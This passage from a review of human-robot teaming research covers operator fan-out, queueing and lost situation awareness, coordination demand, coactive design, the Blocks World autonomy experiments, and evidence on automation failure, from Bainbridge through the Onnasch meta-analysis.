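The feasibility test assumes that neglect and interaction times follow a fixed schedule. In practice, robots need help at irregular times, and when two need it at once, one has to wait. Wait time is the time between a robot needing help and the person attending to it.

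Factory engineers have long faced the same problem when machines break down and a repairman can fix only one at a time. *Machine-repairmen problem*, a chapter of lecture notes on manufacturing, gives the formulas. A running machine corresponds to a robot working alone, and a repair corresponds to an interaction.

Suppose one operator has four A robots, whose neglect times average 60 seconds and whose interaction times average 20 seconds. Both follow exponential distributions, in which many times are short and a few are very long. The ratio *NT* / *IT* is 3, and the share of time in which exactly *k* robots are working is proportional to 3^*k* / *k*!. For *k* from 0 to 4, this gives 1, 3, 4.5, 4.5 and 3.375, which add up to 16.375.

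The operator is free only when all four robots are working, which happens 3.375 / 16.375 = 21% of the time. Because the operator is busy the other 79% of the time, an interaction ends about every 20 / 0.79 = 25 seconds, and each robot gets a turn about every 101 seconds. In that time, a robot works for 60 seconds, spends 20 with the operator and waits for about 21. On average, 4 × 60 / 101 = 2.4 robots are working. Without queues, the cycle would last 80 seconds and an average of three robots would be working.

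The same calculation for other team sizes gives this table.

| Robots | Operator busy | Average wait per request | Robots working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0 seconds | 0.75 |
| 2 | 47% | 5 seconds | 1.4 |
| 3 | 65% | 12 seconds | 2.0 |
| 4 | 79% | 21 seconds | 2.4 |
| 5 | 89% | 32 seconds | 2.7 |
| 6 | 95% | 47 seconds | 2.8 |

Each added robot contributes less than the one before, with no abrupt change at four, the limit given by the fan-out formula. A fifth robot still adds something, but the total can never exceed three, because at that point the operator is always busy. A perfectly organised team would reach that maximum with four robots.

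Whether four robots are too many depends on how much harm a delay does. A robot that stands still while it waits for a new search area loses 21 seconds of work, but an aircraft that waits 21 seconds for a change of course may fly into danger. Operators may also perform worse when they are this busy. Studies cited by Cummings and Mitchell found that performance suffers significantly when people are occupied more than 70% of the time, and by that rule the operator should have three A robots.

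Making neglect times more regular would not shorten the average wait, because with exponential interaction times only the average neglect time matters, not the spread. The spread of interaction times does matter, so an engineer who eliminated the occasional very long interaction could shorten the queue even if the average interaction time stayed the same.

Sharing operators also helps. The lecture notes give an example with 60 machines and 10 repairmen. If each repairman looks after six machines alone, 35.3 machines are running on average. If all ten share the 60 machines, the average rises to 39.7, just below the limit of 40. This assumes any repairman can fix any machine equally quickly, but an operator who has never seen a particular robot may need extra time to work out what it has been doing.

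### Robots whose operator has not noticed

In the best-known study of waiting, queues caused the smallest part of the delay. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, divided a vehicle's delays into three parts. Interaction wait is the time a vehicle waits while the operator works on its problem. Queue wait is the time it waits because the operator is busy with another vehicle. Wait due to lost situation awareness is the time it waits because the operator hasn't realised it needs help.

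Interaction wait is already part of interaction time, so only the other two need adding to the formula. With *WT* for their sum, it becomes:

fan-out = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated unmanned aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. The aircraft flew planned routes by themselves. The operators mainly had to revise the plans when targets or threats changed, which happened 7 times in one half-hour session and 13 times in the other. They also answered questions from a simulated commander.

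The display came in four versions, and three people used each. The "manual" version listed the schedule as a table and the "passive" version drew it as a timeline. In the "active" version the computer also marked periods when the operator was likely to be overloaded and suggested changes to relieve them. The "superactive" version instead armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, which is level 6 on the ten-level scale.

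Interaction wait averaged 81.5 seconds, queue wait 35.0 seconds and wait from lost awareness 263.7 seconds. Lost awareness made up 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. In typical cases, an operator forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling over its target, or let an aircraft fly into a threat area without trying to turn it.

Cummings and Mitchell counted time as lost awareness when an aircraft needed attention and the operator was not engaged in any task. They tracked engagement through mouse movements and clicks, which can't fully distinguish an operator who has missed a problem from one who is looking at it and thinking. Some of the 264 seconds may therefore have been interaction time. Even if half of them were, lost awareness would still have taken several times longer than queueing.

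Including the waits from the busier session in the formula lowered predicted capacity by between 36% and 67%, depending on the display. The drop was 36% for the superactive display, which had taken over the arming and firing. Its users had short interactions but still failed to notice some of the problems that remained. The automation had reduced their work without ensuring that they knew when to step in, so a designer who counted only the work removed would have set the team size too high.

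In the busier session, users of the active display had more queue wait than those with the passive or superactive display. When they had nothing urgent to do, they kept adjusting the schedule to clear the overloaded periods that the computer had marked. The computer's suggestions sometimes removed one conflict and created another, so there was always more to adjust, and meanwhile aircraft went unattended. Here a more capable system led to more interaction, much of it wasted.

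With three people per display, the study is too small to rank the four versions with confidence, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from it. The correction also has a weakness, because wait time depends on how many vehicles the operator already has. In the queue example, the wait with four A robots gives a fan-out of 60 / (20 + 21) + 1 = 2.5, but the wait with two gives 3.4. Anyone who uses the formula needs to measure the wait in a team about as large as the fan-out it gives. For the A robots, that size is just under three, since the wait with three gives 2.9.

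Cummings and Mitchell present even the corrected figure as an upper limit, and later research supports this. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested the two most common fan-out models and found that both overestimated what people achieved. In their own model, the robots' abilities set only the maximum. The real figure falls further below it as the gap between what the robots can do and what the operator thinks they can do grows. In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) attributes the older models' overestimates to variables that mix the robot's capability with the person's behaviour. Neglect time is probably one of these, since it also depends on how much the operator trusts the robot.

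### Robots that depend on each other

All these formulas assume independent robots. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) drew a link between the robots in their diagram of a team and suggested that this link might need its own class of measurements. They set it aside because the robots in their study had separate tasks.

Michael Lewis's group at the University of Pittsburgh tried to measure that link. Imagine two robots pushing a box down a corridor. If one gets ahead, the box turns and the operator has to correct the other, even though that robot was working perfectly well. The group called the time spent on such corrections occupied time. A robot's coordination demand is the share of its neglect time that the operator must spend on its partners to keep them in step with it:

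coordination demand = occupied time / *NT*

It ranges from 0, when the operator can spend all of the neglect time on other things, to 1, when the partners take up all of that time.

Fourteen people pushed a simulated box with two robots in three eight-minute sessions, and did a matching task when they had time to spare. In one session they had two identical robots and only joystick control. In another they could also give the same two robots waypoints, and in the third they had waypoints but one robot was a less capable model. With joysticks alone, nobody managed any of the matching task, so coordination demand was 1. Waypoints brought it well below 1, because both robots could move at once while the operator looked away. In the sessions with waypoints, coordination demand was significantly higher for the mismatched pair than for the identical pair, as was the total share of the operator's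 time that the team took up.

A rough calculation shows that this kind of link greatly reduces the number of robots working, because each added robot causes its own stoppages and lengthens those caused by the others. Suppose several A robots push one load, and all of them must stop when any one needs help. Each robot still runs for an average of 60 seconds before it needs help, so a pair stops every 30 seconds of movement and a team of four every 15. After the usual 20-second interaction, the operator spends 10 seconds realigning each of the other robots. An average of 1.0 robots would then be working in a pair, compared with 1.4 in a pair of independent robots. In a team of four, an average of 0.9 would be working, compared with 2.4 if the four were independent, and the operator would be busy 77% of the time.

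Autonomy can take over some of this work if it manages the link between the robots. In another Pittsburgh experiment, 19 people searched a simulated building with three mapping robots, which had no cameras, and three camera robots, which made no maps. An operator could mark a victim only where a mapping robot had already been, so the two kinds had to stay close together. When the mapping robots followed the camera robots automatically, the coordination demand of the camera robots fell sharply. People spent less time on control and found slightly more victims, though the difference in victims found could have been due to chance.

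Coordination demand needs careful interpretation because it can rise when robots become more useful. When the group gave the mapping robots a sensor range of 20 metres instead of 5, people found more victims, but the mapping robots' coordination demand rose. The researchers had expected the longer range to make the search easier. They think people used it to plan longer routes, which took more time per instruction.

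### How much the neglect account can absorb

Much of this fits the neglect account with some changes. Queues and lost awareness lengthen the wait, and monitoring a larger team lengthens the interaction. Even two robots pushing a box can count as one machine, with a neglect time and an interaction time for the pair. But someone then has to measure the pair, and the formula was attractive because it seemed to allow predictions about a team from measurements of a single robot. Those measurements can't show how much work the robot's partners will cause.

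It works less well when people change their methods, as the operators who posted robots by zone did, and it doesn't measure the value of what a robot finds. *Teams*, a chapter of an online survey of human-robot interaction, describes fan-out as only a guideline for designers. It also reports that some researchers would rather ask how many people a given set of robots needs, and that others consider the question badly posed when the robots' main job is to gather information, as in a search.

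*Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams* (2010), a later Pittsburgh study by Wang, Lewis and Chien, is relevant to that last objection. Thirty pairs of people searched a simulated building for victims, each pair sharing 24 robots for 25 minutes. Half the pairs set waypoints by hand. The other half had robots that planned their own routes and signaled to nearby robots where they were going, to avoid collisions and search different areas. These operators no longer had to navigate the robots or coordinate their routes.

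The pairs with self-directing robots explored 14% more of the building than the pairs using waypoints, and found an average of 15.9 victims, compared with 12.3. The pairs using waypoints couldn't keep up with their fleet and left about four robots without a single instruction. The neglect school would predict this benefit.

The remaining interactions took longer, however. After selecting a robot, operators took an average of 31 seconds to mark a victim with the self-directing robots and 19 with the others. Wang and colleagues note that operators first had to work out the robot's situation, for example by stopping it and finding it on the map. This is probably harder when the robot has chosen its own route, although the study did not test this explanation directly. The self-directing robots covered more ground by themselves, but people still had to recognise what the cameras showed. Teams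 using these robots failed to mark victims who appeared on camera 70 times per team, compared with 43 for the other teams.

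## The case that more capable robots need richer interaction (2004 to 2014)

Operators in the last Pittsburgh experiment took longer to mark a victim when the robots had chosen their own routes. Other researchers had been predicting for several years that capable robots would create this kind of work, though many were thinking of robots in homes, hospitals and offices rather than fleets with a single operator.

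Most industrial robots of the early 2000s worked in areas closed to people. Factory staff set them up with programming languages and simulation tools, and had little other reason to interact with them. Service robots, such as nursing assistants and home helpers, had to share rooms with people who might have no training, so they needed abilities that even a highly capable welding arm does not. Engineers fitted some of them with sensors that tracked people, and a few research robots learned people's routines so that they could move out of the way.

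The prediction assumes that employers will give capable robots jobs that involve people. An employer who puts one in a sealed warehouse avoids most of the interaction. The collaboration school's claim is therefore stronger as a forecast of where capable robots will work than as a general law about autonomy.

### A scale that ends in collaboration

Goodrich and Schultz (2007), in *Human–Robot Interaction*, a survey of the field, proposed a scale of how people and robots interact, from direct control by a person to collaboration as peers. Near direct control, designers mainly need an interface that reduces the operator's mental load, while near peer collaboration they need to give the robot the cognitive skills to deal with a person naturally or efficiently.

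Most earlier scales ended at full autonomy, but this one ends at peer collaboration. In *Autonomy*, the chapter that contains the scale, Goodrich and Schultz write that a robot peer must be able to act with full autonomy at appropriate times and may also need social skills. They therefore suggest that peer collaboration could be harder to achieve than full autonomy. They add that autonomy is useful only insofar as it supports beneficial interaction between people and robots.

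Michael Goodrich had also worked on the neglect curve and fan-out, so he helped found both accounts. The same chapter offers neglect tolerance as a practical measure of a mobile robot's autonomy, with the caveat that it leaves out the kind of intelligence that shows in conversation. These positions are compatible because neglect time measures only how long a robot can work alone. A fire crew might want a robot that can search a floor alone for twenty minutes and can also explain to the medic what it found.

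The scale sorts designs but gives no evidence that robots move along it as they improve. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues complained that the scale was little more than a history of the field, with peer collaboration added as a direction for future research.

### Scientists and a distant rover

Better evidence came from *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction* (Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, 2007), a two-year observational study of a science team working remotely with an autonomous robot explorer in a desert. The researchers wanted to know how the scientists reached "common ground" with the robot, meaning an accurate, shared understanding of its surroundings, plans and actions.

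The causes of misunderstanding changed with the robot's level of autonomy. When it had less autonomy, the scientists mostly lacked context because they could not watch it carry out their commands. Stubbs and colleagues thought that watching would have helped the scientists resolve many of the problems. When the robot had more autonomy, the scientists also had trouble working out why it had made certain decisions. Only the robot could perform some actions, and in those cases the scientists had no authority over it.

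Suppose the scientists asked for a picture of a rock and received a picture of bare ground. With a robot that only follows commands, they would check whether somebody had entered the wrong coordinates or the camera had pointed the wrong way. If the robot could also choose its own targets, they would have to consider a third explanation, that it had rated the ground as more interesting than the rock. A better view of the desert would help them check the first two explanations but not the third, which depends on the robot's reasoning.

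The study is useful because its users had real scientific work to do, unlike the students who drove robots through mazes. But it covers only one project, and things other than autonomy, such as the users' experience, can change over two years. It is evidence that autonomy changes what people need to ask, but not that they spend more time asking.

### Self-sufficient and self-directed machines

Johnson and colleagues, who worked mainly at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida and Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, turned such observations into a method for designing robots. They first divided autonomy into self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to do a task without help, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control while it does the task. For example, a search robot may be able to climb a staircase without help but have orders to wait for permission.

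People trust a robot too much when they let it decide more than it can competently handle, and they waste its abilities when they let it decide less. A robot with little ability and little authority is a burden because somebody has to do nearly everything for it.

The remaining case is a robot that is both competent and free to use its abilities. In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) argue that teams with such robots often run into opacity, meaning that team members can't keep track of one another's state and actions. This is their main disagreement with the neglect school. A robot can perform well for an hour without attention, but its teammates can still work badly because they don't know what it is doing.

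The ten-level scale also makes opacity hard to see. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) discusses a machine at level 6, which selects an action and carries it out unless a person stops it. Its position suggests that it is semi-autonomous. It is fully autonomous in the sense of being self-sufficient, because it can do all the work itself, but the paper says it has no autonomy in the sense of being self-directed, because everything it does is subject to a person's direction. The paper also points out that the original 1978 table described a single decision step, and that later writers applied it to whole systems. Thomas Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

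Johnson and colleagues wanted designers to ask what people and machines depend on each other for. If a computer lists the options and chooses one only when asked, the person can see the options and influence the choice. If an engineer removes the request to save time, the computer ranks higher on the autonomy scale, but the person loses the list and the chance to influence the result. The scale measures the gain in autonomy but not these losses.

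### What teammates need from each other

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) sets out the full method. It centres on interdependence, defined as the relationships that people and machines rely on to manage the dependencies in shared work. Some dependencies are "hard", meaning that the work cannot go ahead unless they are met. For example, a robot that cannot open doors needs somebody to open them. Others are "soft", meaning optional but helpful, as when a firefighter mentions that the back stairs have collapsed. Johnson and colleagues think that how teams handle soft dependencies often separates the great ones from the good.

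Help can create new dependencies. Their example is a blind person with a guide dog. The person needs the dog to navigate, and once they have the dog, they also need a way to tell it where to go. Similarly, when a robot takes over the search of a building, people need to tell it which floor matters most and find out which rooms it has finished.

To manage interdependence, people and machines need what Johnson and colleagues call observability, predictability and directability. A system that the roboticist Terrence Fong built in 2001 had all three. When his robot could not tell whether it could drive through an obstacle, it sent a picture to a handheld screen with a yes-or-no question. The picture let the person observe the obstacle. The person could also predict that the robot would ask before driving on, and could direct it by answering. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself,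 so the dependency was soft.

Johnson and colleagues' method calls for only enough of each property to support the relationships that the designer has chosen, because they warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little. They say they developed it for robots in sophisticated roles, such as medical assistant or co-worker, and not for teleoperated robots or those whose basic autonomy still works poorly.

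They make two broader claims for why people will stay involved. One is that autonomy is always frail, and that teamwork can make up for its failures while more autonomy cannot. This is too strong, since a robot can recover without anyone's help by using a spare sensor or planning its route again. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that some failures will be ones no engineer foresaw, and that a person who understands the situation may be able to deal with them.

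The other claim is that people will want access to a system that works for them, whether or not it needs their help. Johnson and colleagues cite a finding by the computer scientist James Allen about planning software. A typical planning system of the late 1990s only let people add a new course of action, which accounted for less than 25% of the interactions Allen counted. Much of the rest involved summarising, clarifying and discussing how to solve the problem. Estimating the human work from the number of plans requested would have missed most of it.

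### Picking up a hose

The method's main tool is an interdependence analysis table. The designer breaks a job into steps, then rates how well one team member can perform each step and what the others could contribute. The Florida group made one for the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which teams controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a slow connection. The table below shows four steps from one job, picking up a hose, with words in place of the original colour ratings.

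| Step | How well the robot can do it | What the operator can add | What the team built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the hose | Has to balance by itself | Very little, because signals take at least half a second | A reliable walking program |
| Recognise the hose | Not at all | Essential help | A virtual hose that the operator drags into place on a 3D model |
| Position the hand | Fairly well, with some failures | Optional help that improves reliability | A preview of the arm, green if the position is possible and red if not |
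| Check the grip | Not at all | Essential help | A view of the 3D model from any angle |

The first row fits the neglect school's view, since the operator could not usefully help keep the robot upright and the engineers tried to make that help unnecessary. In the other rows, the robot did part of the work and the operator did the rest.

The group also tried to automate the grasp. Engineers first recorded a successful sequence of movements and had the robot replay it, but neither the operator nor the robot could check the grip during the replay. After many failures, they changed the program to run one step at a time and show the next movement in advance. Any error still meant abandoning the sequence and writing a new one, so the final version also let the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

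The team ran 50 of these scripts over five attempts at the hose task. Half of them needed no intervention. In an average attempt, the operator paused the scripts nine times to check on progress and corrected them seven times. Eight scripts failed, and the team recovered from all eight failures. Automation saved the operator some work, and the operator could do the rest only because the engineers had kept a way for them to take part.

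The Florida team came first among the 26 teams in the competition with 52 of a possible 60 points, while the second-place team scored 39. The winning robot still fell 12 times. DARPA had limited the teams' communications to encourage autonomous solutions, and the Florida team accepted a penalty for using more of the connection.

The result is good evidence that a team can do very well with this approach, but weaker evidence that the approach is why it won, because the teams also differed in their engineers, operators and walking software, and the account comes from the winners. The competition also doesn't show how many operators a fleet would need, since each robot had people working on its task throughout. An employer with fifty humanoids would still need to find out how many of those pauses and corrections were worth an operator's time.

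### An experiment with coloured blocks

Johnson and colleagues tested their central claim more directly in the 2012 study, using a computer game called Blocks World for Teams. Two players have to deliver blocks from nine rooms to a drop zone in a set order of colours. Each player can see only the blocks in the room they are in, and neither can see the other. In this experiment, one player was a person and the other was a computer-controlled agent.

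The researchers wanted to rule out the usual reasons for trouble with automation. The agent made no mistakes and remembered everything it had seen. It searched for blocks the way most human players did, so that people would find it easy to understand. It communicated with its partner only to report that it had completed a task.

Twenty-four students at Delft, aged 19 to 39, practised until they were proficient and then played once at each of four levels of autonomy.

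| Treatment | What the person could tell the agent | What the agent decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single actions, such as "go to a room" or "pick up a block" | Nothing |
| 2 | Combined actions, such as "go to and enter a room" | Nothing |
| 3 | "Find a colour" or "deliver a colour" | Which room to search |
| 4 | "Achieve the goal" | Which room to search, which colour to seek and when to deliver it |

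The researchers ranked the treatments using both the ten-level scale and neglect tolerance. The scale did little to distinguish treatments 1 and 2, because the person made every decision in both. Treatment 2 ranked higher on neglect tolerance, because its agent could carry out two actions in a row and so could be left alone for longer. In treatment 4 the agent could finish the whole game after one command, so its neglect tolerance was infinite.

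Participants ranked the agent as less demanding to work with as its autonomy rose, and the differences between treatments were far too large to be chance (the test statistic was 34.2, and the threshold for significance was 7.8). The number of commands also fell, and the neglect school would expect both results.

Participants also ranked how aware they were of what the agent was doing and would do next. Their awareness declined with each increase in autonomy, so opacity rose. The statistical evidence was even stronger than for burden (49.7 against the same threshold of 7.8).

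Johnson and colleagues had predicted that these two effects would counteract each other, so that performance would improve with autonomy up to a point and then get worse. The average completion times had that shape, but the differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.20). Differences at least this large would occur about one time in five even if autonomy had no effect on speed. The researchers suggest that the game was too variable to reveal an effect. Completion times varied by about 160 seconds from run to run, while a typical coordination error, such as duplicated work, added about 30 seconds.

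They also note that 83% of participants did not get their fastest time in treatment 4. This is weak evidence of a difference, because 75% would be expected to get their fastest time in another treatment even if all four were equally fast. The 83% corresponds to 20 of 24 people, compared with an expected 18, and a result at least that high would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

The mistakes are more informative. In treatment 4, the person and the agent sometimes carried blocks of the same colour, which wasted one of their trips. This hardly ever happened in the other treatments. The agent also blocked the person from entering a room far more often in treatment 4 than in any other. Players lost ten blocks in the experiment by dropping them in a hallway or delivering them in the wrong order, including five in treatment 4 and three in treatment 1, where the person was busiest. Ten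 losses are too few to support much of a conclusion, but the wasted trips and blocked doorways fit the researchers' explanation well.

The agent spent much less time idle at higher autonomy, but this did not make the team faster. The players entered about as many rooms and delivered about as many blocks in every treatment. Choosing a treatment by the agent's idle time would therefore have favored treatment 4, with no gain in completed work.

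When asked which team had performed best, 63% of participants chose treatment 3 and 17% chose treatment 4. Participants also had a statistically significant preference for playing with the treatment 3 agent again. Some said they could anticipate what it would do, and one described it as automatic while still leaving them in control. Others called it the cleverest agent, although the agent in treatment 4 could do more by itself.

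### What the silent agent can and cannot tell us

The agent did not report its actions, which limits what we can conclude from these results. In treatment 1, participants knew what the agent was doing because they had just told it what to do. As autonomy rose, these commands disappeared, and the researchers did not replace them with another source of information. Some increase in opacity was therefore inevitable, and the experiment cannot show how much of it would have remained if the agent had shared information.

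Johnson and colleagues deliberately left out that support to see what happens when designers add autonomy without considering interdependence. They answer the objection that the experiment is artificial by pointing out that many real systems are just as opaque. That is a fair defence of the experiment as a warning to designers, but it does not show that a highly autonomous agent needs a great deal of interaction. A short message whenever the agent picked up a block ("carrying red") might have prevented most of the wasted trips, and would have taken a second or two to read.

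Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022) distinguish transparent robots, which share what they are doing, from explainable robots, which also share why. They caution that explanations can overload people with information. The block players mostly needed to know what the agent was doing, but the scientists with the desert rover also needed to know why, which is harder to convey in a few words. Opacity was a problem for both groups, but fixing it for the scientists would probably have taken more human time.

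The experiment still exposes a gap in the neglect school's formulas. The agent in treatment 4 had infinite neglect time and needed only one command, so by the fan-out formula one person could manage any number of copies. Yet even a single copy got in its partner's way. Neglecting the agent hurt the person's performance, which neglect time doesn't measure. As with the two robots pushing a box, a designer would have to measure the performance of the whole team.

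In *RT4T*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues also describe a second Blocks World study. It used only human players, rather than taking the obvious next step of giving the same agent the missing support and repeating the comparison. Twelve people played in teams of two, three, four, five, six and eight, so some must have played in more than one team. They could talk freely.

The researchers made the teams more interdependent by requiring more complicated sequences of colours, and players then made more attempts to coordinate. About 60% of all communication was updates that the game did not strictly require, such as which colours were in a room or that somebody had picked up a block. Players mostly described what was in the rooms and divided up the work when the sequences were simple, but progress updates became the most common kind of message when they were complicated.

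The silent agent never gave these updates. Johnson and colleagues take the updates' frequency as a sign that they were important, which is plausible, but people also say many things that don't affect the result. No team had to play without talking, so the study cannot show how much the updates helped. It does support a narrower version of the collaboration school's claim, that people exchange more information when their tasks depend more on each other. Here the task caused the increase, since nobody's autonomy changed.

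### An agent that adjusts its own autonomy

A later experiment let the robot communicate and varied how much it did. In *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace*, Salikutluk, Schöpper and colleagues (2024) built a game in which a person and a robot sort deliveries in an office. Only the person can pick up documents and only the robot can pick up their labels, so neither can finish a folder alone. Either can answer the doorbell when a new delivery arrives, but the person cannot always see it ringing.

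Fifty people took part, ten with each version of the robot, and each played three eight-minute rounds. With no autonomy, the robot waited for commands. With low autonomy, when it saw a problem or a more urgent job, it asked what to do. With moderate autonomy, it suggested an action and waited for approval, and with high autonomy, it acted and then informed the person. The adaptive version switched between these behaviours. When it was confident about which label the person needed, it brought the label over; otherwise it asked.

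The last column below divides the total number of questions and suggestions that the robot displayed by the 30 rounds played with each version.

| Robot's autonomy | Average team score | Commands from the person | Robot's questions and suggestions per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 206 | 30 | 0 |
| Low | 197 | 31 | 73 |
| Moderate | 203 | 19 | 38 |
| High | 211 | 16 | 5 |
| Adaptive | 220 | 17.5 | 21 |

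Salikutluk and colleagues conclude that performance was best with the adaptive robot, whose teams had the highest average score, but none of the differences in score were statistically significant. Those teams led the high-autonomy robot's teams by nine points, about two books' worth, while scores within each group typically varied by more than 30. Teams with the high-autonomy and adaptive robots accepted significantly more deliveries than the other teams, because the robot answered the door itself.

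The low-autonomy robot interacted most, displaying a question about every seven seconds. People responded to only 27% of these questions, and some said they missed messages because they were concentrating on their own work. Here more autonomy led to less interaction even though the task required two parties, which favours the neglect school. The size of the reduction is uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. The high-autonomy robot's reported total for all interactions, which should include commands, is 8.4, about half the number of commands alone.

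But participants wanted more from the robots than to be left alone. Those with the less autonomous robots wanted them to take more initiative, and those with the moderate robot complained about having to approve routine jobs such as sorting books. The researchers had designed the high-autonomy robot to sometimes bring a label of the wrong colour. People then wanted it to be more accurate, but they usually coped by sending it back or switching to a document that matched the label, so the errors had little effect on the score.

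Participants were least receptive when the robot asked them to change their own plans. The high-autonomy robot made 140 such suggestions, and people responded to about 15% of them. One participant was already on the way past the doorbell and was annoyed when the robot asked them to answer it. Many participants with the high-autonomy and adaptive robots wanted the robot to learn their habits and fit its work around them. Such a robot would need to understand much more about its partner, and might have less reason to interrupt them.

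## Evidence on people who are needed only rarely (2014 to 2024)

Most of the office robots ask their partners questions or make suggestions many times in a few minutes. Other automated systems need a person only a few times a week or a year. By the neglect school's formulas, these systems are the easiest to staff, because their neglect time is so long that attention demand is close to zero. Researchers who study factories, aircraft and cars have instead examined how well people perform on the rare occasions when such systems need them.

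### Bainbridge's prediction

Much of this research goes back to *Ironies of Automation*, in which Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who try to remove the operator still leave the operator the tasks they couldn't think how to automate. The operator of an automated plant has to watch the system and take over when it fails. Because automation removes the easy parts of the old job, the operator also loses the practice needed to do the hard parts.

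Her examples come from process plants. An experienced operator who changes a setting by hand brings the output smoothly to its new value in a few actions, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Physical skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching a computer run the plant may have become inexperienced. That operator will usually take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal running.

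The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone answering an alarm has to act on whatever they can immediately see.

Constant watching can't make up for this. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on a source where very little happens for only about half an hour. Alarms can monitor the system instead, but somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Managers can make operators write down readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller may also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it is too large to control.

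A long catch-up period can undo much of the benefit of a long neglect time. Suppose a robot works alone for two hours and then needs five minutes of help, which gives a fan-out of 25. If the operator also needs 20 minutes to work out what the robot has been doing, the fan-out drops below six.

Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on operator training, a cost that attention demand does not include.

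Large fleets may partly avoid the problem. Bainbridge observed that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice from their normal work. Someone managing 25 robots that each need help about every two hours would get a request about every five minutes, and so would stay practiced at solving common problems. But they would know little about any particular robot, and might still see the most serious kind of failure only once in a career.

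### The first experiments

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this prediction in 1995. Participants worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make decisions. The program's role varied across the five steps described earlier, from none to full automation. Then the program failed and participants had to decide for themselves.

Participants with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. People who had been working under full automation had the lowest percentage of correct responses, according to a chart from the experiment reproduced in a review of aviation automation by MITRE, a US research organisation. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because people had moved from actively processing information to passively receiving it. They recommended intermediate levels of automation to keep the operator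 involved.

The experiment supports Bainbridge's claim about awareness but could not test the claim about skills, which fade over months or years. MITRE's review cites a 2006 study that comes closer to testing the claim about skills. It found that pilots who used automation had weaker manual flying skills and a less effective cross-check, the habit of scanning the instruments in turn.

Another laboratory experiment produced different results. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber had 30 people do a dynamic control task at various levels of automation. At higher levels, people tended to have better situation awareness and a heavier workload, the opposite of what most researchers expected.

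### Eighteen experiments together

Linda Onnasch and three colleagues pooled such results in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They wanted to test what they called the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees that the higher they are, the farther they fall. The hypothesis is that more automation improves results while it works but makes them worse when it fails.

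Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment, first from least to most automated and then on each outcome. They counted two conditions as tied on an outcome unless the difference was statistically significant. The correlation between the two rankings is 1 if the outcome rises with every step of automation and −1 if it falls with every step. The table gives the average correlation over the experiments that measured each outcome.

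| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with automation | Rose / no clear change / fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 | 12 / 3 / 1 |
| Second task, automation working | 8 | +0.29 | 3 / 5 / 0 |
| Workload, as rated by the operator | 12 | −0.24 | 2 / 4 / 6 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 2 / 4 / 5 |
| Main task, by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 1 / 3 / 5 |

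The evidence is strong for the benefit in routine work, fairly strong for the loss after a breakdown (*p* = 0.03), and weaker for the effect on awareness, where the *p* value is close to the usual limit of 0.05. Onnasch and colleagues also reported a *p* value of about 0.05 for workload, but their test statistic (*t* = −1.28 over 12 experiments) corresponds to about 0.11 on the one-sided test they used. The drop in workload could easily be due to chance, which is a problem for the neglect school, although attention demand measures time rather than how hard people feel they are working.

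Ranks do not measure how large any of these effects are. Responding half a second later after a breakdown would count the same as losing the aircraft. None of the pooled experiments trained operators with automation that fails, and earlier work had found that such training affects performance, so a company that trains its staff this way might see a smaller loss.

### From analysing to choosing

Onnasch and colleagues then looked for conditions that made the trade-off worse. The clearest was a change in which of the four functions described earlier the machine helped with. In six experiments, the machine helped with analysis in the less automated condition and helped choose what to do in the more automated one. In those six, the correlation between automation and routine performance rose to 0.68, and the correlation between automation and performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90.

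A search robot that highlights warm shapes on its camera feed is helping with analysis. The operator still has to look at each shape, consider where it is and decide whether to send in a crew. If the robot also recommends whether to send a crew, the operator can accept the recommendation without doing any of this. When the robot later fails, an operator who made these decisions has been assessing the building all along, while one who received recommendations may only have been approving them. Onnasch and colleagues relate this to a finding from memory research that people remember material better when they produce it themselves.

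The explanation is persuasive, but the −0.90 is based on very little evidence. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both were run by the same three researchers, two of whom co-wrote the meta-analysis. Other laboratories would need to replicate the result before it could justify a safety rule.

Onnasch and colleagues found no medium level of automation that gave the benefits without the costs, which casts doubt on Endsley and Kiris's recommendation. Onnasch's team advised that, where a poor takeover would have serious consequences, people should stay involved to some extent in choosing and carrying out actions.

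### The automation conundrum

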